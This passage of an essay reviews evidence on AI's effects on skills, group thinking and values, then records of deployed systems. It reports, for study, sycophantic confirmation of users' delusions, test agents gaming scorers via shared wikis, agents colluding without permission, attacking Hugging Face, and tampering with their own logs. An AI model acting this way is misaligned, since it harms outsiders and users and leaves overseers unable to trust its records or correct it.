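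These people may have failed to learn a skill rather than lost one they already had. The same may be true of people in a programming trial by Shen and Tamkin, where access to AI left them with a weaker grasp of an unfamiliar software library. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which describes that trial, says such results don't establish durable skill loss. It also cites a study that found no later decline after AI help.

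The most suggestive evidence that experienced professionals lose skill when they use AI comes from non-experimental data on colonoscopies. Before several clinics introduced AI, their doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Other things may also have changed, such as the mix of patients.

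Whether people gain skill from using AI depends largely on who does the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy themselves while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a large effect. This supports Guest's point that a device can build skill in one use and block it in another, and it suggests that a city could use AI to train its finance staff.

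But a city that judged its finance office by output might not notice which kind of AI use it had. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, against 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. The more useful finding is that people's results with AI overstated how well they would do without it, so the office's figures could keep improving until the system failed.

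### Accepting wrong answers

Skill also matters when a working AI gives a wrong answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether twelve faces were on the whole more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI system with a built-in bias. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Working with the system also made their own judgements more biased.

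Whether switching a third of the time is too often depends on when people switch. Suppose a clerk gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, an AI system gets 90% right, and their mistakes are independent. Then only the AI is right on 18% of questions, and only the clerk is right on 8%.

| What the clerk does when they disagree | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 80% |
| Switches at random a third of the time | 83% |
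| Always switches | 90% |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 98% |

So the pair beats the AI alone only if the clerk has some idea of when the AI is wrong. Cui and Yasseri (2024) reach much the same conclusion in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review of research on groups that combine people and AI. These groups can outperform both people alone and AI alone when their abilities complement each other, when people know where the AI tends to fail, and when their trust matches its reliability. For example, people and AI together have detected faked videos better than either did alone. Explanations from the AI don't reliably correct misplaced trust, because in some studies they made people more likely to accept its advice whether or not it was right. Cui and Yasseri also mention citizen-science projects where adding AI made the work more efficient but drove volunteers away.

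This is a narrative review, so it gathers examples and conditions but doesn't calculate how often mixed groups win. Some of the abilities it lists as missing from AI, such as interpreting context in language, are much less obviously missing now. That matters because the clerk contributes less as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, only the clerk is right on just 0.8% of questions. Wrongly overruling the AI in one in twenty of the cases where only the AI is right would make about 1% of the answers wrong, which is more than the clerk could correct. A city that looked only at accuracy would then remove the clerk. That reasoning works for questions with a right answer, such as whether an invoice is genuine, but not for the choice between a library and a clinic, which has no right answer.

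### Whether people come to write and think alike

A group can also get worse at thinking while each member gets better. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several controlled studies that suggest this. Doshi and Hauser found that story ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. Padmakumar and He found less variety among argumentative essays that people wrote with a model. Anderson and colleagues found the same for brainstorming, though each user felt more productive. Using different companies' models may not help much, because people's writing still tends to converge in style, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

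In a made-up example, fifty residents each send their city council one idea for an empty building. If each draws at random from 100 equally likely ideas, the council receives about 40 different ones. If they all consult similar models and draw from only 20, it receives about 18. All 18 could be better written and better argued than before, but the best idea might still be missing.

The evidence that AI makes people more alike is stronger for writing than for belief. An analysis of 880,000 texts, also described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found that the style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, all three companies' models moved people in the same direction, but neither people's rankings of their values nor their advice detectably converged. People can shift in the same direction and still differ from one another as much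 as before, but if such shifts continued, the whole group would end up with different views.

### AI that helps people decide together

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues tested in Britain in 2024. Group members wrote down their opinions on a question, and the system drafted a statement that the group might accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system helped people find common ground better than human mediators did. The revised statements won more approval than the first drafts, and groups ended less divided than they began. The first drafts reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revisions gave minorities somewhat more weight. The researchers repeated the result with a representative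 sample of the British population.

For the groups to become less divided, some people had to change their opinions, as Jakesch and colleagues' participants did. Unlike those participants, people in the mediated groups knew what the system was for, gave it their own words to work from, and could object to the result. Those are good reasons to trust the process more, but a mediator that quietly drew everyone towards one side would also make a group less divided.

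*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. It compares how people's opinions change after a conversation with AI to how opinions changed in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens receive balanced information and discuss an issue before giving their views. The experiment covers six models and twelve topics, with a control group that chats about travel. If the two patterns match, the AI has probably moved people's opinions roughly where good information and discussion would have. This is closer to the test of endorsement than an approval rating is, but it depends on someone's judgment of what counted as balanced information in the original polls.

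AI can also make people more open to correction. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a guided conversation raised intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, by 0.41 standard deviations. The gain was just as large two weeks later. Many people would welcome such a change if they knew of it, so an influence isn't bad just because it lasts.

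The main limit on AI-assisted deliberation may be human patience. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes giving people AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would let far more people take part, in a sense, but it would replace their thinking instead of extending it. For example, a resident who deliberates may change their mind after hearing from a neighbour who can't climb a library's steps. If AI representatives do the listening, residents may get a fair compromise without ever hearing the reason for it.

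### How long the changes last

Experiments that checked again later found very different rates of fading.

| What had changed | How much was left | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on personal interests | None detectable | After the next task, about six minutes long |
| Moral verdicts on particular scenes | All | Two weeks |
| Intellectual humility | All | Two weeks |
| Opinion of social media | 60% | Three weeks |
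| Opinions on political issues | 36% to 42% | One month |
| Willingness to donate to charity | None detectable | About four and a half months |

The one-month figures come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o. The charity result comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In that paper's other experiments, about 14% of the AI's effect on opinions remained when the researchers contacted people again, while the human experts' effect was no longer detectable.

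Repeated influence probably doesn't add up simply, which makes it hard to estimate from these numbers what years of daily use would do. Suppose one conversation moves an opinion by 0.1 standard deviations, and 40% of that shift is left after a month. If the effects simply added up and faded at the same rate, the total shift would level off at about 0.17 standard deviations with one conversation a month and about 3.3 with one a day. The daily figure would put the average person beyond nearly everyone in the original population. That is hard to believe, and Velez and colleagues' results count against it, since their weekly surveys showed no clear build-up and people who heard more arguments moved no further. But eight weeks of occasional hints can't show what ten years of relying on one source would do.

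A changed opinion may not lead to changed behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style and found that the ones that changed opinions most were not the ones that got people to act. The experiments on writing assistants measured only what people wrote and said they believed, so they can't show whether anyone would vote differently.

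Changes in values are even harder to study. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, unrelated to AI, whose effects on people's reported values were detectable four weeks later, so brief experiences can sometimes have effects that outlast them. But that exercise targeted values directly, whereas the concern about an artificial collective is that values would shift over decades as a side effect of convenience, and that children would form theirs with AI from the start. Testing this in an experiment would require a control group of people who agreed to grow up without AI. Observational studies can cover longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), for example, uses data from a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and finds that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. Researchers have also studied people's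 conversations with Claude. Neither the platform data nor the conversations show what the same people would have come to care about without AI.

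## What records of systems in use show

Researchers chose most of the tasks in the experiments on people and on groups of agents. Records of systems in use show what people ask an assistant when nobody is paying them to, and what agents do when their work has consequences outside a laboratory. But nobody controlled the conditions, so causes are harder to identify.

### What people let Claude decide

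*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to estimate how often they risk leaving people situationally disempowered. The researchers define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment.

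Suppose a resident is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a local forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might nudge her into ranking jobs above wildlife, though she cares more about wildlife, which would distort her value judgement. Or she might understand the forest and want to save it, but have the assistant write her letter to the council because she is short of time. If the letter misstates her view, her action is distorted even though her beliefs and values are intact.

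This definition doesn't count the loss of a skill by itself or a lack of power, though both matter elsewhere in the debate. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver is no less empowered, though Guest would be more concerned about that loss. Even a prisoner can see his situation clearly and act on his own values. A resident could therefore do well on all three measures in a city whose agents ignored her.

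The researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next. They compare this to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and explains the illness, and so has many chances to override what the patient wants, but a good one doesn't. Similarly, a message that someone sends exactly as Claude wrote it may say just what they meant.

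Each conversation got a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential.

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude lets a small factual error pass | Claude supports a doubtful belief | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user sometimes asks what Claude thinks is right | The user regularly has Claude rule on right and wrong | The user leaves moral judgement to Claude as a matter of course |
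| Actions | The user asks for direction on minor choices | The user regularly hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in many parts of life |

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest. In a test against human raters, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a loose standard, because two raters picking at random from the four levels would come that close 62.5% of the time. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

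Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion wherever the potential was at least moderate. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270), but no distorted value judgements.

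These shares are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.048% would be 48,000 conversations a day in which someone adopted or acted on a false belief with its help. The risk also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. A city that used AI only to reconcile its accounts would resemble the software users. If it used AI to choose between a library and a clinic, the 8% figure may be a better guide to the risk, because that choice involves values, as advice about a marriage does.

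In some of the worst conversations, users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them they were right. The user usually proposed the false belief and asked for confirmation, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Some users then ended relationships or moved home. When Claude's influence distorted what users did, they had often sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. They regretted sending them, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

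Finding no distorted value judgements is not very reassuring, because the method could detect actual distortion only if it showed up in the same conversation, for example because the user came back to complain. People may regret a message within the hour but see nothing to regret in a shift in their own values. The researchers did find some distorted value judgements in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. They didn't follow people over time in either sample, so the study can't show whether long use of Claude causes value drift.

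### What the users approved of

The rated sample contained more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, each with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs also scored above average. Those with distorted value judgements or actions scored far below average, but the researchers identified many of these by the user's regret, which partly explains the low ratings.

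A user who has just heard that a conspiracy is real will be pleased with the assistant that confirmed it. The test of endorsement is meant to catch this problem, which appears here in actual use. Most of these conversations would also pass the tests of origin and responsiveness, since the user chose the subject and Claude followed the user's lead. A slightly less responsive assistant might have served these people better.

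Because such preferences also feed into training, the researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answer was disempowering about as often when there were more answers to choose from. This suggests that training an AI with such a model would neither create the problem nor fix it, though the prompts were artificial.

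The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the rise, but a change in who leaves ratings might. Suppose 100 people rate their conversations, 40 of them because Claude failed at something simple, and three of the other 60 conversations are risky. If a better model ends the simple failures, only those 60 ratings remain, and the risky share rises from 3% to 5% even though the number of risky conversations hasn't changed. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

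### Who was talking on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They founded a religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and appeared to be inventing a private language. Moltbook would have been a striking example of a group acquiring aims that nobody gave it if the agents had done this unprompted.

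People probably started much of it. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts. Agents on the site normally read and post on a fixed schedule, every four hours or more. When an owner tells an agent to post right away, the gaps between its posts become less regular. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores well above 1.

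Li treats scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. Li then traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the site's design, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

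The timing of an agent's posts doesn't reliably show whether the agent or its owner had the idea. An owner could tell an agent to found a religion and then let it preach on schedule, and the agent would count as autonomous under Li's method. Li tested the method mainly by using a security breach that took the site offline for about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. That fits Li's reading, but it may show only that these agents had attentive owners. Promotional language, which might also be a sign of human influence, had no clear relation to timing.

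Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. Journalists found that anyone could post as any agent through the site's exposed database. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments in Li's data. Lee and colleagues argue that programs with little autonomy, such as those that carry out a trading firm's fixed strategy, make up a society of their operators rather than of agents. Much of early Moltbook seems to fit that description.

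### Whether the agents changed one another

Some agents did run on their own, and Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether taking part in Moltbook changed them. They measured how similar posts were by using a language model to represent each post's meaning as a list of numbers. The average post soon barely changed from day to day, but individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents hardly adjusted to the votes they received or to the agents they talked with. No agent kept its influence for long, and the agents had no shared memory of which members were influential.

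In the naming game, by contrast, groups soon agreed on one letter. On Moltbook, agents' success didn't depend on agreeing, and contact was usually brief. In Ning Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents almost never returned a comment. So putting many agents in one place doesn't seem enough to give them common norms. These findings come from the site's first weeks, though, and norms could take longer to form.

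*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers activity on Moltbook until October, including about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents. The agents' collective behavior looked surprisingly human. A few posts attracted huge discussions while most got little attention, and a ten-hour-old post gained comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Voting differed from that on Reddit, where a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it had only about six times as many.

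Similar statistics don't show that the agents had formed a society, because a site that puts new or popular posts first would probably produce similar patterns whoever was reading. The discussions grew wider but hardly deeper, which is consistent with agents replying once and moving on. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than 90%. De Marzo and colleagues think people couldn't have directed so many posts one by one, but they acknowledge that nobody can fully verify how autonomous the agents were.

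The four tests are of little use for judging Moltbook because nobody gave the site as a whole a job to do. Its main lesson for an artificial collective is that what agents write can be misleading evidence of whose purposes they serve. A reader who took the manifestos at face value would have concluded that agents were developing purposes of their own, but many of those purposes probably belonged to the agents' owners.

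### Agents that copied what was in front of them

A group of agents on a public wiki imitated one another much more closely. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could write on some small German wikis, and began using them to help one another through a timed test without being asked to cooperate. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines 5,929 edits from 1,201 accounts whose names the agents had chosen. A typical account was active for about two hours, and the agents remembered nothing afterwards, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only by reading what they had left.

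New agents picked options roughly in proportion to how common they were in what the agents could see. If two in ten recent names contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. The same was true of wording. Suppose that a share ρ of the examples on a page use form A, and the rest use form B. The chance that the next agent writes A is then about

μ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>)ρ,

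where μ<sub>A</sub> is the chance of writing A after seeing only B, and μ<sub>B</sub> is the chance of writing B after seeing only A.

For example, some agents called the fourth round of the test "R4" and others called it "#4". Agents that saw only "#4" on the page still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. If agents that saw only "R4" wrote "#4" 4% of the time, agents on an evenly split page would write "R4" about half the time. The first agent to write on a page could therefore nearly settle which name later agents used. Usage tended to become consistent within each page but differed between pages. When the majority usage on a page conflicted with recent usage across the site, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

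The wiki and Moltbook results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues measured what agents wrote about, while the wiki study measured names, choice of page and wording, and an agent can adopt another's vocabulary without sharing its interests. The wiki agents also had a practical reason to write in a way the next reader would understand. De Marzo and colleagues know what was visible to each agent but not what it read, so some of the matching may have other causes.

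If the rule holds more widely, a council could guide its agents by putting good examples in their shared notes, but an attacker could use the same method to mislead them. The wiki also shows how agents can pursue a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI presumably wanted to measure how well each agent could answer the questions. An agent that copied an answer from the wiki might score higher, but the score would be a less accurate measure of its ability. The wiki edits began more than six weeks before agents from the same testing system broke into Hugging Face, but did not become public until September.

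### Two large groups at work

Two cases from 2026 involved hundreds of agents working on one project. In the first, people assigned the project. Anthropic announced in September that its biology laboratory had used about 950 Claude agents to search DNA databases for 21 hours. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the agents found an unusual DNA pattern in the genomes of viruses. It seemed to belong to a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what it did.

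Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called a scientific discovery attributed to Claude "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. The team had been sharing that work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic answered that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists couldn't read them. Mestre didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

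What the case shows also depends on who deserves the credit. If people chose where to look and what counted as interesting, the agents extended human thinking, much as a telescope extends sight. If the agents made most of those judgements, the case shows that a large group of agents can stay on an assigned task for most of a day and produce something experts find interesting. Even then, it would be one success that a company chose to announce, and it would be hard to say how many similar searches strayed from the task or found nothing.

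In the second case, agents took on a project nobody had assigned. In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some of the exercises were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents began exchanging messages without permission, at first largely to get help and later to find ways to cheat. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

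According to an early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR concluded that most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had found answers that would have passed, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that some agents did want solutions to particular exercises, and others wanted access they could share.

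| Test | DNA search | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passes, because people assigned the aim, though how much they guided the search is disputed | Passes only weakly, because people set the exercises but nobody asked for an attack |
| Benefit | Unclear until someone learns what the enzymes do | Fails, because it harmed an outside company and undermined the exercises |
| Responsiveness | Unknown, because no public account describes anyone changing the aim partway through | Unknown, though people couldn't redirect an attack they hadn't noticed |
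| Endorsement | Anthropic was pleased, while Mestre disputed how independent the discovery was | Fails, because neither company had agreed to it |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened. The agents might have stopped at once if someone had told them to, but during that week OpenAI didn't know there was anything to correct. Some agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Investigators found altered entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The changes were mostly meant to fool the scorer and seldom seemed meant to deceive people. But people rely on the same records, so successful tampering would have misled them too.

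### What the break-in says about agents' goals

The agents never stopped trying to pass their exercises, so the attack wasn't goal drift in the plainest sense. But they treated a passing score, which was only a proxy for skill, as worth harming an outsider for. The attack fits well with Bostrom's argument about useful means, since information and access help with almost any task. It fits poorly with Heylighen's expectation that learned values would filter out harmful steps, because agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

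Thorstad's caution also holds up, because none of these findings shows the agents seeking lasting power. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written before the break-in, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. "Overstepping" understates the scale of the July attack, but its aim was similarly narrow.

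The group also developed an organisation that nobody had designed. One agent took on much of the coordination and, during its active periods, sent about a tenth of all assignments. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work traceable to it. List and Pettit's account of group agency would suggest that developers had to examine how the group divided its work to know what it was doing. Moltbook's agents had no such lasting leaders, perhaps because they had no common task.

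Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. This resembles the self-sacrifice in Shulman's superorganisms, although an agent that had an impossible exercise, or assumed it had already disqualified itself, had little to lose. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, but this made no visible difference because hundreds of others were willing.

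The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200, but that rate can't be applied to AI agents in general because the 1,200 were far from a random sample. Agents usually found the message board while looking for a way to cheat, and those with impossible exercises had the strongest reason to look. Most of the activity also came from one unreleased OpenAI model known for its persistence, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. Agents running another model, with exercises they could solve, might have behaved quite differently.

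Commenters on *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong pressed this point. One cited METR's estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and argued that the exercises themselves were an important cause. This seems right, but it should not reassure a city much, because councils also give impossible instructions, such as cutting every department's budget without reducing any service.

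### Who keeps the records

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test what would have happened with different exercises or without the message board. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. One of the analysing agents described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, though the investigators saw no specific evidence that the agent did this on purpose.

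The Claude study has a similar weakness, because Claude models rated conversations with Claude, and two of its authors worked for the company that sells it. Other companies' assistants behave differently and attract different users, so the rates may not apply to them. The researchers published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the work. The wiki record is the most open, because the person who ran the wikis had no stake in how the agents looked and helped release every edit.

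The Claude study also doesn't compare Claude's users with people who got their advice elsewhere. Someone who asks a friend whether a partner is toxic often gets a firm verdict too, and the friend has usually heard only one side. Claude's 8% would be an improvement if friends distort judgement in 10% of such conversations and alarming if they do so in 1%, but no one has rated a million conversations between friends to find out. The researchers suggest interviewing users, following them across many conversations and running randomised trials. A trial could give some users an assistant that asks what they care about before it answers, then ask all participants months later which decisions they regret.

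Even a simple count is missing for groups of agents. The public hears about a search that found something or an attack that did damage, while thousands of uneventful runs go unreported. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations. To calculate a rate from such a log, companies would also have to publish how many groups of agents they ran and how often a person stepped in to correct one. Without that last figure, a group that people had corrected several times would look the same in the records as one that had never needed help.

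## Whether human purposes should keep their authority

Counting how often people corrected a group of agents would show who had final authority, but not whether people should have it. Some human aims may be mistaken, and many will change. If agents come to understand some matters better than people do, it will no longer be obvious that people should be able to overrule them. Whether they should depends partly on what counts as an improvement in people's values.

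### When a change in values is growth

Suppose a resident used to think that families should look after their own elderly parents, and now thinks the city should. She might have changed her mind after a year of talking to exhausted carers, which looks like growth. Or she might have changed it after ten years of reading budget summaries with praise for the city's care homes and no mention of families, which looks like drift. She ends up with the same view either way, so knowing her view isn't enough to tell which happened.

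Values would seem to have improved over time even if they had changed at random. Random changes usually leave distant generations' values further from today's than recent generations' values are, so people who judge the past by their own values would see earlier generations gradually approaching the truth. People often conclude that values have improved because earlier generations' values now seem worse, but random change would produce the same impression.

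Carlsmith also notes that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force Greek values on the future. But he points out that nearly anyone, even a being who wanted as much suffering as possible, would be glad that the process that produced them gave them the values they have.

He suggests asking the earlier people instead. Aristotle defended slavery. If he would have come to agree that it was wrong once someone explained why, then abolition was growth by his own standards, and preventing it would have been a mistake. The same test gives mixed results for lending at interest, which many medieval Christians condemned. Those who objected because loans ruined borrowers might have objected less after seeing an ordinary mortgage, while those who thought God had forbidden such lending might not have.

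Hanson doubts that reasoning drove most past changes in values, so he would expect many of our ancestors not to accept our values even after reflection. Carlsmith suspects Hanson overestimates how horrified they would still be. He adds that if Hanson is right, this is an odd reason to relax about the future, because it means our descendants' values would horrify us even if we fully understood them.

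The simplest standard is to judge every change by the values people hold now. It requires no guesswork, and nobody can meet it by flattering people into new opinions. But applied in Aristotle's Athens, it would have preserved slavery. Two other standards allow for growth. One is to judge a change by what people would want if they knew more, and the other is to judge it by how it came about.

### What people would want if they knew more

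The best-known version of the informed standard comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and having box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that the first very powerful AI should work out humanity's volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. The AI should then act on that volition where people's volitions agree.

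Extrapolating what a person wants can involve much more than supplying missing facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. But Fred actually hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be appalled at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. He measures how far an extrapolated conclusion is from the present Fred by how hard it would be to explain to him. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree; at a medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious; and at a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

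Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should extrapolate the friend's wishes only a short distance, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. He would let an AI extrapolate further, with precautions. The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our very distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but not filling our lives with them. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

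He also meant the extrapolated volition to be a starting point that could replace itself with something people preferred, including ordinary voting once their decisions matched their volitions. He saw an advantage in humanity never handing its destiny to an outside god. But until people were wise enough, the extrapolated volition could overrule a choice if it predicted that the choice would later horrify them, so the city would sometimes get what its residents would want if they were wiser rather than what they asked for.

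Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the proposal, limits the AI to what most existing people would predictably want in common. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, while disagreeing about much else.

### Wealth, status and mood

The main problem with the informed standard is that values depend on more than information. Suppose a city has a surplus and could build a concert hall or lower taxes. A resident who struggles to pay her rent wants the tax cut. If her income doubled, she would want the hall, even without learning anything new about either option. A recent promotion might make her think that large differences in pay are fair, and a bad night's sleep might make her want more police.

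We can write what she wants as V(i, w, s, m), where i is her information, w her wealth, s her status and m her mood. Extrapolation replaces i with much better information, i\*. But V(i\*, w, s, m) still depends on w, s and m, so somebody has to choose them. If the AI imagines her as rich, it ignores that she is poor, but if it imagines her as poor, it records a preference she would drop after a pay rise. Becoming far better informed would probably also change her mood, and perhaps her sense of her own status.

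Yudkowsky's partial answer is to let people's own wishes determine which parts of themselves count. Most people would rather be judged by what they want when calm and rested. But they also make that choice in a particular mood, and an angry person may believe he sees most clearly when angry.

A better answer uses his rule about disagreement. The AI could imagine each resident at many levels of income, status and mood, and act only on what nearly all of these versions want. All of them would oppose poisoned drinking water. If only 55% of them wanted the concert hall, the AI would leave the decision to the residents. This standard survives the objection but is much narrower. The AI could use it to rule out some disasters, but probably not to draft a budget.

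### A process people can accept

Under the third standard, a change in values is legitimate if it comes through a process that people could accept without knowing where it would lead. In *Better Futures*, a series published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a very good future without first agreeing on what that future looks like. This idea gives the standard a goal. In a viatopia, many moral outlooks could flourish, many futures would stay open, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection.

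One way to find such a process is to imagine an opponent running it. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and feared making a mistake, and what advice they would give him. Each side might advise the other not to trust their present selves and to include everyone in the extrapolation, since neither could usefully tell the other to adopt its own creed. In the city, residents who want more roads could ask whether they would still accept the agents' summaries as fair if the agents favoured buses.

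The three standards give different verdicts on some cases.

| Change | By present values | By better-informed wants | By an acceptable process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slave-owning city abolishes slavery after open argument | Loss | Growth, if the slave owners would have agreed on reflection | Growth |
| Slanted summaries make residents stop wanting a library | Loss | Loss, unless the full facts would have had the same effect | Loss |
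| Agents secretly talk residents into a view they would have reached anyway | Loss | Growth | Loss |
| A fair and open debate makes residents crueller | Loss | Loss, if they would regret it once they knew more | Growth |

The last row shows that process alone isn't enough, since a fair procedure can produce a terrible result. Who takes part is also a problem. The slaves in the first row would presumably have had no vote, and Yudkowsky worries about infants, whose wishes don't include growing up. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future has to come about by a just or legitimate process.

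Even so, the third standard seems the most useful for a collective of agents, because people can check parts of it while the change is happening, such as whether residents know who is influencing them, whether critics are heard, and whether a later council can reverse the result. The informed standard is still necessary to detect the case of the cruel majority.

### The case for handing decisions to AI

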